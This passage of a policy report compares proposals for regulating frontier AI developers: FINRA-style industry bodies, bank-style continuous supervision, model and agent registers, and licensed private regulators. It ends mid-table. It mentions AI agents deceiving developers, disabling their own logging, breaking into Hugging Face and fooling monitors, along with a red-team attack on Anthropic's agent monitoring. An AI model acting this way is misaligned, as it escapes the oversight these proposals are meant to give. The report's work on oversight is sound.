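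In April Thomas wanted minor changes, including new benchmarks, to take effect immediately, as they do at FINRA. By July he had concluded that the supervisor must approve every new rule, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can give government power to private parties. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed rule change, and at last summer's pace OpenAI could release three or four models in that time.

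The history of securities regulation suggests that supervision of self-regulating bodies tends to get heavier. In 1934, Congress left the exchanges largely to govern themselves. As an early chairman of the SEC, William O. Douglas said that the government would keep a "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". After self-regulation repeatedly fell short, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, expects the same to happen to an AI version, with approvals and appeals added until it is nearly as slow as the agency it replaced.

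Frazier would instead charter several smaller private bodies, each under an agency that knows the field. The body for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and the one for biology to the health department. The private bodies could update technical standards continuously, but only the government could block a model. This arrangement would probably keep testing fast. It would also divide responsibility for risks that span fields, such as an agent that deceives its developer to hack a laboratory's computers, although Frazier would have CAISI set a minimum standard for all the bodies.

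### What industry money does to a regulator

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Kat Duffy and Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute, raise five questions about the FINRA model for AI. The first is whether the regulator would be independent of the companies that fund it. They compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies are paid.

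Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the grades, but the borrower pays for them. S&P charged investors until 1974, when it followed Moody's in charging borrowers instead. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers, and rose to match them after S&P switched. The increase came in bonds where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the borrower, such as those that would bring in higher fees.

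This evidence is unusually good because it comes close to an experiment in which only the source of the money changed, though it doesn't show that the lower grades were more accurate. The conflict of interest became very costly when the agencies rated securities built from home loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded.

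A borrower who disliked one rating agency's grade could go to another agency, but a broker can't leave FINRA and stay in business. Because membership and fees are compulsory, paying FINRA gives brokers much less power over it. An AI body would have this protection only after the law required developers to join. During Hassabis's voluntary stage, a developer that expected a bad result could withhold its model and its fees, so the body would be under the most pressure while it was still trying to prove that its tests worked.

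Not everyone considers FINRA a strict regulator, even though its fees are compulsory. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it didn't label any in the first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which had identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients include law firms that sue brokers, so it has some interest in finding fault, but anyone could check its count against public records.

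*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, is the largest study of misconduct in the financial advice industry. They used FINRA's public database to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. They counted events such as customer settlements and regulatory penalties as misconduct, and found that 7% of advisers had a record of it. At some of the largest firms the figure was above 15%. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

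On these numbers, FINRA let many people with a record keep advising the public. The study can't show whether a government agency would have done better, because it has no comparison group of similar advisers under a different kind of regulator. FINRA deserves some credit for publishing the records that made the study possible. Under Google's plan, audit reports would be confidential, so researchers couldn't do a similar study of AI.

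Nguyen and colleagues would address the conflict of interest by separating three functions that FINRA-style proposals combine. These are writing safety specifications, building the testing infrastructure, and running the evaluations. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks, but not for the specifications, which define what counts as safe. A company might still influence how a tool works, but it couldn't use its contribution to lower the pass mark.

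This remedy closely fits the evidence from bond ratings, where the agencies' main failing was to grade too generously. It also gives up part of the scheme's appeal. If industry fees cannot pay the people who write the specifications, Congress or a foundation would have to provide enough money to match the developers' salaries. Writing specifications takes fewer engineers than testing does, so the cost might be manageable.

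### Five members instead of thousands

FINRA has more than 3,200 members. If five frontier developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide 20% of its income. A company with that share has influence even when the law requires it to pay, because its engineers know the most about the tests, its managers will meet the body's staff constantly, and testers who want another job afterwards have very few places to apply.

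Punishment also becomes harder. When FINRA expels a small brokerage, the customers move to another firm and the market is barely affected. Suspending one of five frontier developers could cut off thousands of businesses that had built products on its models, and possibly parts of the government. Both the standards body and the developer would know this, so a threat of suspension might not be credible.

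A few large members can agree among themselves in ways that thousands cannot. Stock exchanges used to quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares they examined, dealers almost never used odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at the customers' expense. FINRA's predecessor regulated those dealers, but outsiders exposed the practice. The SEC afterwards required more public representation on that regulator's board.

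Developers might similarly agree on tests that all of them expect to pass, or on rules that mainly burden others. Meta would have good reason to object if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules for open models. A coordinated slowdown might be the most valuable thing such a body could do in an emergency, but competitors who agree to hold back their products are normally breaking antitrust law. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception for cooperation on safety.

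Having few members also has advantages. Bernie Madoff hid his fraud among thousands of brokerages, whereas a supervisor with five companies to watch could know each of them well. (The SEC, which has no industry members, also missed Madoff, despite several warnings.) Rival developers may help the supervisor, because each wants the others to face the same scrutiny. Thomas thinks some member will always gain from a particular rule being enforced. That seems right for rules that affect the companies differently, but not for a costly precaution that all of them would rather avoid.

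In April, Thomas proposed giving every member company a seat on the board. By July, he wanted the members to elect representatives instead, so that no company could easily push rules that favoured itself. He also wanted independent governors to outnumber those representatives by two or three. He would fund the body by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This spreads the cost more widely, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of that computing power, and all three develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do.

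### Secrets, access and trust

Nguyen and colleagues' other four questions concern national security, access and talent, measurement and legitimacy.

An AI standards body would handle more dangerous information than the confidential business records FINRA's examiners see. A report on exactly how a model broke into a power company's controls, for example, could serve as instructions for an attacker. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. Google suggests giving the body's staff security clearances. Clearances would let them see classified information about threats, but independent governors without clearances might then have to vote on a model's release without seeing the main evidence.

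Outside evaluators can now see a model only if the developer agrees, usually under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A voluntary body would face much the same limits. Even a compulsory review just before release, like the federal one, would miss accidents during development. Thomas would have examiners check the whole life of a model, from the selection of its training data to monitoring after release, and would also require models for internal use to pass safety tests. This would be much closer to FINRA's inspections of brokerages, and would need a far larger staff than Hassabis's review.

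FINRA's examiners can compare a broker's trades with a written rule, but AI evaluators have no settled method for deciding whether a model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues note that models soon master the available benchmarks, evaluators often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can become outdated when the system changes. Updating tests every quarter would help with the first problem but could temporarily make the others worse, because evaluators would have less time to learn what a score on each new test meant. A body that charged for certificates would also have a financial incentive to overstate its confidence in the results.

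Google hopes that other governments will recognise models the FARO has verified, in return for American recognition of their own checks, but officials in Brussels or Seoul may hesitate to rely on a body that American developers pay for. The American public may also have doubts, since the proposed tests concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave out jobs and privacy. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as proposing rules. A narrow remit is easier to defend for a technical body than for the government as a whole. Google does propose separate policies for employment and privacy, but those would mostly rely on existing law, with no new regulator to enforce them.

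### Could the SEC supervise it without a new law?

An AI standards body with FINRA's powers would almost certainly need a new act of Congress. The Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC register and supervise particular kinds of self-regulatory organisation, mainly stock exchanges, clearing agencies and associations of brokers and dealers. An association of AI developers is none of these. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations, but Google's paper notes that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. That arrangement also required an act of Congress.

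Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering selling shares to the public when Bloomberg reported Bessent's plan. Going public would bring them under the SEC's disclosure rules. The SEC could then punish a company that misled investors about a model's risks, but it still could not require the company to pass a safety test. The SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising private regulators, but Thomas doubts that it has the technical skill or security clearances to supervise one for AI. He would build the supervisor out of CAISI.

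Even with a new law, the courts would limit what the private body could do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. An AI body would therefore need a government decision before it could force a developer out of the market. Hoefer also proposes that the law expire after five years, so the body would have to persuade Congress that it had improved security without becoming a cartel.

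The president could start something smaller without Congress. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can protect companies from antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements at the government's request. Developers could write testing guidelines together and submit them to CAISI, and federal agencies could refuse to buy models that did not meet them. That would give developers with large government contracts a strong reason to comply, but a developer that sold nothing to the government could still release a model that did not meet the guidelines.

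## Continuous supervision of AI companies on the model of banking

Most of the industry bodies proposed in 2026 would test a model shortly before its release or audit a company once a year. In American banking, the same officials supervise a large bank all year round. They read its internal reports, meet its managers and choose what to examine next, whether or not the bank is launching anything. No country supervises AI developers this way, though the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

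Much of the legal argument for supervising AI companies continuously, as regulators supervise banks, comes from Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Under his proposal, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the company submitted to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. Depending on what they found, they might offer informal advice, require changes, delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

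Bennett builds on this in an essay about what he calls "dedicated continuous supervision", in which each company has its own permanent team of officials who monitor it lightly all the time and periodically examine particular subjects in depth. The team need not work in the company's offices. British bank supervisors tend to work from their own offices, while American nuclear inspectors work at the power plants, where the pumps and valves are.

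Continuous supervision is expensive and gives officials a lot of power. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would allow it only where no other regulation would work, where the stakes outweigh the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could succeed. There is a good case that frontier AI meets the first two conditions, since fixed rules go out of date quickly and the possible harms are very large. It is harder to say whether supervision would succeed, and most of the evidence comes from banks.

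### A bank supervisor's year

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank groups. *Supervising large, complex financial institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how such teams work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Each team plans its year around the risks it thinks matter most at its bank. It spends most of its time reading the bank's existing management reports, some of them daily, on business lines, risks and internal controls. The team also meets people at the bank, from directors to specialists, and asks questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

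Suppose the monthly reports show that a bank's lending to office developers is growing quickly. The supervisors ask the head of lending why, and if the answer doesn't convince them, they plan a targeted examination. For several weeks, examiners read a sample of loan files and check how often the bank's risk department challenged the valuations. If it rarely did, they send the bank a list of "matters requiring attention", with deadlines. They may also ask several banks the same questions at once, which is called a horizontal examination. The team's conclusions affect the bank's confidential rating, and a poor rating can stop it from buying competitors.

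Bank examiners mainly check that a bank manages its own risks competently. They do not approve each loan, but they look at individual loans when they doubt what the bank has told them.

### The same routine at an AI developer

An AI supervisor would likewise start with the documents the company's safety staff rely on. Developers have already shown outside evaluators some of this material, including the reasoning models write out before they answer. Bennett thinks supervisors would seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

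| | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | Trading losses, cash, breaches of internal limits | Alerts from systems that monitor AI agents, security logs, new internal uses of models |
| Quarterly | Loan quality, capital, results by business line | Test results, share of research done by AI, share of that work people check |
| Once or twice a year | Examination of one business or risk | Attempt to repeat a safety test, or to defeat the company's monitoring |
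| After an alarm | Daily calls, cash forecasts, limits on new business | The agent's full record, a list of similar agents still running, limits on their access |

David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already carried out one such examination by invitation. He spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A supervisor could do the same at every developer without needing an invitation.

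Suppose an agent working on a company's training code switches off its own logging on a Tuesday night. The supervisors see the alert on Wednesday morning, ask for everything the agent did that week and find out which other agents run on the same model. By Thursday they have asked the teams at the other developers whether anything similar has happened, and have told the company to suspend such work until it can explain the episode. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports would not yet have passed, and the episode might never meet the state's definition of an incident.

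The team would still miss things. A developer's agents produce far more text than 20 people can read, so the examiners would depend on summaries and alerts that the company designed. Employees can also avoid putting concerns in writing. Bank supervisors face the same problem and deal with it partly by deterring concealment. A company they catch withholding information can expect much closer examination afterwards.

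A more serious difficulty is that AI has no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. The ratio divides the money that shareholders stand to lose by the bank's loans and other assets, adjusted for risk. If a bank has $6 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-adjusted assets, its ratio is 6%. If the requirement is 7%, the supervisor can show that the bank falls short without having to argue about whether it is safe. An AI examiner who thought a company's safeguards were weak would have no comparable number to cite.

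Bennett replies that the lack of agreed measures is a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That is fair as a comparison between the two, but an examiner with nothing firm to cite will find it harder to overrule a confident company, or to persuade a cautious boss to do so. Some partial measures are available. One is the proportion of AI-written work that people check:

review rate = reviewers × checks per reviewer per day ÷ AI outputs per day

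If the agents make 2,000 changes to the code in a day and ten engineers can each check 24 of them properly, the review rate is 12%. If the agents' output doubles and the company hires nobody, the rate falls to 6%. The company could raise the rate by having its engineers approve each change after a glance. Examiners who visited often might notice that a 15-minute check now took 30 seconds.

### How many supervisors, and whose side are they on?

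Supervising five developers with teams the size of the Federal Reserve's, 15 to 20 people each, would take 75 to 100 people. An AI supervisor would also need specialists to run the same tests at every company, which adds 30 people if there are six for each of five kinds of risk. Lawyers, security staff and people to review the teams' conclusions might add another 25, for a total of 130 to 155.

The team sizes come from experience, but the other two figures are guesses. The EU's AI Office had 72 people working on compliance and AI safety in July 2026. If each of the 155 supervisors cost $1 million a year, Thomas's estimate for a very good AI engineer, the total would be $155 million a year. If the industry paid, that would be $31 million for each developer.

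An AI company may warrant as many supervisors as a giant bank despite having far fewer employees, because headcount is a poor guide to how much there is to supervise where AI agents do a growing share of the work. JPMorgan Chase had about 240,000 employees in 2014, so a team of 20 meant one supervisor for every 12,000 of them. A team of the same size at a developer with 5,000 employees would mean one for every 250.

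Supervisors who spend years with one company may come to see things its way, a form of capture that needs no bribe or job offer. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia business professor, why it had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs and dismissed after seven months. Segarra said she was dismissed because she would not soften her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and courts dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her finding was correct. In her secret recordings, which journalists published in 2014, colleagues worry about how the bank would react to criticism.

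Wills collects remedies that bank and nuclear regulators have used. Supervisors can rotate between companies at least every five years, and wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised. Other officials can review their work, or a colleague can be assigned to argue against the team's view. Horizontal examinations also help, because they show a team used to one company's habits how other companies do things.

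Rotating supervisors loses some of the knowledge that justifies a permanent team, but the loss can be gradual. A team of 20 that replaced four people a year would turn over completely in five years, and at any time most of its members would know the company well. It may be hard to keep AI supervisors that long, because a developer would have good reason to hire someone who can explain how its monitoring fails.

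A long ban on joining the industry would reduce this temptation, but would also put off many of the best candidates, who may not want to spend years out of a field that changes quickly. The government could pay them during the ban, or offer higher salaries from the start. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) suggests housing the work in a national laboratory, which can pay more than an ordinary agency.

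### Regulating the company instead of the model

Bank supervisors oversee a bank as a whole, whatever products it sells. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI law should work the same way. Their illustrative rule would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The laws of the EU and the three American states instead start with how much computation was used to train a model.

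It is getting harder to decide which models to supervise by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer may use one model to write training material for the next, and it is unclear whether that computation counts. Failed and restarted training runs also complicate the count. A small model that takes longer to answer each question can outperform a large one, as OpenAI's o1-mini did in 2024 on some coding and mathematics tests, although its training probably used far less than 10^26 operations. Annual spending is easier to measure, and the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

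A rule could refer directly to dangerous abilities, as the federal government's secret cyber benchmarks do. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings regulation, companies have a reason not to look for one. Continuous supervision removes that reason, because a company is supervised whether or not it looks.

Some of the most serious risks have little to do with any particular model. A spy might steal a training method, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that can veto a release. A review that takes models one at a time might also approve two that are more dangerous together than apart, such as a skilled agent and a model that knows a lot about viruses.

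Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A drug maker rarely does anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it has left the factory, so regulators can concentrate on the product, but a bank's mistakes can make a sound product risky overnight. A model that runs on its developer's computers is more like the bank's product, because the developer keeps changing the safeguards, the tools and the model itself. Open models fit the comparison less well, because supervising the company has little effect once it has published the weights.

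A spending threshold would also cover well-funded laboratories with no products, which the FRONTIER Act's revenue test exempts. Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries, but bank and tax law have long had rules for treating related companies as one, and with so few developers an attempt would be easy to spot.

The threshold would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier. Supervisors could afford a permanent team for each of five developers, but not for each of 500. Ball and Ramakrishnan still think the leading developers would need special attention, since new dangers are likely to appear there first.

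### Models in use before release

Developers use new models in their own research, often months before releasing them to customers. Such a model may write code for its successor, produce its training data or test whether it is safe. If the model has a hidden flaw, it could pass the flaw on to its successor. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but nobody from the state sees the model or the work.

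ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's examine each AI company's practices, while separate testers evaluate its models. The government would set minimum safety standards. The plan covers companies that have begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would treat internal use of a model as deployment, with the same duties as a public release.

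In ARI's fictional account of a year at a company called Unicorn AI, 10 to 12 examiners work on site. The company must give 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and specialists then have 30 days to test a version without its usual safeguards. They find that the model is better at hacking than the company had thought and has crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. After the lead examiner sends a letter, the company has seven days to propose a remedy. Under its framework, it can't use the model in the meantime.

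A 45-day delay is about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-5.6 and its successor. It would affect a developer's research as well as its sales, which some people would consider an advantage. But the formal evaluation might come too late, since ARI's account exempts training itself. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, safety would depend on whether the resident examiners had already asked how well the company isolated its tests.

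The plan also addresses the danger of AI gradually taking over AI research, which a single test would miss. Each quarter, developers would report how much of their computing power goes to autonomous research and how much of the output people review. They would report major changes within four business days. ARI modeled this scheme on the reports that listed companies file with the SEC. In the fictional version, the resident examiners make their own estimate each quarter, and a large difference from the company's figure prompts questions. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

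Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed list of questions in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They would ask developers how long their models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. They define internal models by what the models are used for, so a model that helps train its successor counts even if customers can also use it. Otherwise, a company could stop a model from counting as internal by releasing it.

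Charnock and colleagues recognise that disclosure can do harm. A rival that learns a company has moved most of its computing power to internal research may rush to do the same, and a description of the monitoring could help a thief, or a misaligned model, to avoid it. They would give regulators the details in confidence and publish a summary.

Confidentiality makes supervisors hard to hold to account. Even in banking, outsiders know little about supervision because it relies on banks' confidential information and many of the supervisors' actions are confidential too, as New York Fed economists explain on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. ARI would have the government publish combined figures for the whole industry, but with five companies these could mislead. If four reviewed 90% of their AI-written work and the fifth reviewed 10%, the average of 74% would hide the fifth company's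 low rate. ARI would also require public summaries on safety, testing and oversight, which should help if they name the company. A law could go further and require the supervisor to publish its own record after any serious incident, including the warnings it gave and when.

Examiners could limit the risk from spies by inspecting model weights only on the developer's premises, as Bennett proposes, so that no second copy exists.

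### Does supervision make banks safer?

The effect of supervision is difficult to measure because supervisors pay most attention to the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison could make supervision look like the cause of the trouble. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) addresses this problem by comparing similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors in each of the 12 districts concentrate on its largest banks, so a medium-sized bank may be among the top five in one district while a very similar bank elsewhere is not. Being in the top five brought 15 to 50% more hours of supervision, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016).

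The banks that got more attention from supervisors had less risky loans and more stable results, and were hurt less when the industry did badly. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. Their shares were less risky but also returned less, so investors may have paid for the added safety.

This is encouraging for anyone who fears that close supervision must stifle a business, but the study has limits. Leading banks in a district may be cautious for other reasons, such as their local reputation, and all three economists worked for the New York Fed. The study also compares banks that had more supervision with banks that had less, so it can't show what would happen in an industry that has never been supervised and where growth depends much more on launching new products.

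But other research has found bank supervision to be inconsistent. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied American banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule, regardless of how the bank is doing. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did, so a bank's rating depended partly on whose turn it was. States whose supervisors were more lenient relative to federal supervisors also had more bank failures.

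Both sets of supervisors used the same rating scale and could see the same capital ratios. AI examiners would have less to guide them and would probably disagree more. The study found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Their leniency seemed to come from giving more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, from having fewer resources. A ban on supervisors joining the industry would not have fixed this, but having a second team examine the same company from time to time might at least reveal such leniency.

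Discretion can also make supervisors too harsh, or harsh for the wrong reasons. American examiners used to consider a bank's "reputation risk", a term vague enough to cover almost any unpopular customer. Cryptocurrency firms and others complained that examiners used it to push banks into dropping lawful businesses, and in 2025 the Federal Reserve stopped using it in examinations. An AI supervisor might similarly pressure a developer over its chatbot's political answers. The law could guard against this by listing the risks that supervisors may consider and requiring them to give written reasons. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Courts offer less protection against informal pressure, because a company that will face the same examiner next year may prefer not to complain.

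The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 is a warning that supervisors may not make good use of the information they have. The bank served technology start-ups, and its assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March its customers withdrew about $42 billion, and it failed the next day.

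The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found that supervisors had seen many of the problems but put off action to gather more evidence, even as the weaknesses grew. In late 2021 they told the bank that its preparations for sudden withdrawals were inadequate, but they continued to rate its management as satisfactory until the summer of 2022. They began to draft an enforcement agreement that year and never finished it. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr partly blamed a less assertive approach under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected that explanation.

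In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's own model showed that its exposure to interest rates was over the limit. The bank changed the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their money, and the model stopped showing a breach even though the actual risk had not changed. Something similar could easily happen at an AI company. A developer whose AI model had crossed a danger threshold in a test might decide that the test had given the model too much time.

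Since 1991, American banking law has tried to prevent delay by requiring regulators to take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital ratio falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered this rule, because its capital ratio looked healthy until it failed. The bank had about $16 billion in total equity and unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it intended to keep, but accounting rules let it leave those losses out of the ratio. An agreed measure can therefore give supervisors a reason to wait when it misses a serious problem.

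Under ARI's plan, a company that disagreed with an examiner about whether a safeguard was good enough would have to stop developing or using the model until they settled the matter. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, carried on as usual while its supervisors collected evidence. The developer would lose time and money every day of the dispute, so it would have a strong reason to produce the evidence itself. But an examiner who was wrong could do a lot of damage, which is one more reason to have someone else check the examiner's work quickly.

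## Registration and licensed private regulators

Continuous supervision works only if the government knows which companies to watch and can hire people who understand them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks governments are badly short of both the information and the expertise. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she argues that the debate over which rules AI needs has skipped the earlier step of building institutions that can produce and apply them. She proposes a register of frontier models, a register of AI agents, and a market in which private firms regulate AI companies under a government licence.

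### A register of models

American law requires cars, pesticides and medical devices to be registered, but the country had no register of AI models when Hadfield wrote. New York will use disclosure statements to register developers rather than models.

Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly first proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. Developers would disclose the amount of computation and data used in training, the sources of the data, the number of parameters, their safety tests, and what they know about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test, but developers that lied or left things out would face penalties. The plan set the initial threshold for registration just above GPT-4 because the government lacked knowledge about models beyond that level, and Hadfield does not claim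 that models become dangerous at that point.

Only officials would see the entries, as with company tax returns. Hadfield leaves public transparency to other laws. Officials who read every developer's entry could notice things that no single company would, such as a dangerous ability that one developer has found and the others have not yet looked for. But outsiders could not tell whether anyone was reading the entries carefully.

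The plan's most original feature is that its sanction works through a model's customers. Businesses that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, just as employers must check that a new recruit is allowed to work. For example, a software firm that sends hospital notes to a model through the developer's API could have its program check the register on every call. If officials suspended the registration, law-abiding customers would stop using the model within minutes, wherever its developer was based, whereas a fine can take years.

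The power to suspend a registration this quickly needs clear limits. Since registration does not depend on meeting a safety standard, the law would have to set out separately what justifies a suspension and how a developer could challenge one. Otherwise officials could act on little more than suspicion to shut down a product that thousands of businesses use.

The register would also miss some of the models that matter most. Developers must register a model only when they seek to deploy it, so a model used only in the developer's own research could stay off the register. Open models are also hard to cover, because a company that has downloaded the weights no longer needs the developer's API. Hadfield is unsure whether such a company should have to check the register, and notes that open models were considerably smaller than GPT-4. This can no longer be assumed, because Meta trained the largest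 Llama 3.1 model with more computation than outside estimates give for GPT-4.

### China's filing system

China already has a register, which requires more than Hadfield's would. A 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms created it, mainly because officials worried about losing control of online discussion. Providers had to file their name, the type of algorithm, details of how it worked and their own assessment of its safety. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have also had to carry out a security assessment and register.

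The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, treats these filings as applications. Providers of public chatbots generally wait for it to accept their filing before they launch. The regulator publishes the names of accepted services, and apps must display the filing number of the model they use. By its own count, it had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The total is surely much higher now.

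*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes the main requirements of a technical standard that sets out what a provider has to test. The provider needs a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking the model's output. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

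China published the standard within about a year of the generative AI measures, much faster than the EU's standards for the AI Act. But a question bank is better at checking whether a model discusses politically banned subjects than at detecting dangerous abilities, because a model's usefulness to someone building a weapon may appear only after days of skilled questioning. Hadfield and Clark say the standard's effect on the quality and cost of Chinese models is unknown. The register is also only one of the state's sources of information. Chinese law requires private companies to maintain a Communist Party organisation, through which officials can see what a company is building, and a democratic government that copied the register would not get that access.

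### A register of agents

Hadfield's second register deals with the more ordinary problem of whom to sue. If an AI agent orders $40,000 of goods and nobody pays, the supplier needs a name and an address to start a lawsuit, but may know only that an agent placed the order. Companies raised the same problem long ago, and the law solved it by requiring each company to register an address and name someone to accept legal papers, so that creditors do not have to track down the shareholders.

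Each agent would likewise have an entry linking it to a person or business responsible for it. This register would have to be public because customers and suppliers need it. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let agents own assets, sign contracts and be sued in their own right, as companies can. Agents would then need money or insurance to pay a claim. If businesses had to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, removal from the register would quickly make the agent worthless to its owner.

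That threat works on agents that trade, but it would have done little to stop the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, since an intruder has no reason to show its registration.

Organisations may need a simpler register of their own for AI agents. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that every agent have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless somebody renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, and only a fifth had a process for retiring agents. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, and they warn that its figures are rough.

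### How a regulatory market would work

A government can use a register to see which models exist, but someone still has to decide whether a model is safe enough. Hadfield and her co-author Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that governments lack the knowledge to write detailed technical rules well, and that leaving the details to industry lets companies make choices about acceptable risk that belong to voters. In their regulatory market, the government chooses the goal and competing private firms find ways to reach it.

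The government first sets an outcome, which can be a number or a principle. The principle Hadfield and Clark suggest for biological weapons is roughly that officials should have high confidence that a model cannot help even skilled attackers get further towards making a toxin. A group of experts then decides which private firms have methods good enough to earn a licence. Every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed firm by a fixed date. That firm sets detailed requirements, tests the developer's models and can impose fines. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a private regulator whose clients miss the outcome. Developers may switch regulators, so regulators have to compete on price and convenience.

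Unlike FINRA, these regulators would compete with one another. Hadfield thinks this competition would attract investment in better ways of testing AI, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

Suppose a government decides that AI agents may take an unauthorised action, such as making a payment nobody approved, in no more than 1 of every 10,000 tasks. It licenses three regulators, and a year later its own inspectors examine a random sample of 200,000 tasks from each regulator's clients. The target allows 20 unauthorised actions per sample.

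| | Method | Yearly fee per client | Unauthorised actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | Runs agents through simulated tasks before each release | $2 million | 14 |
| Regulator B | Monitors live tasks with its own AI system | $3 million | 6 |
| Regulator C | Reads the developer's test reports | $1 million | 44 |

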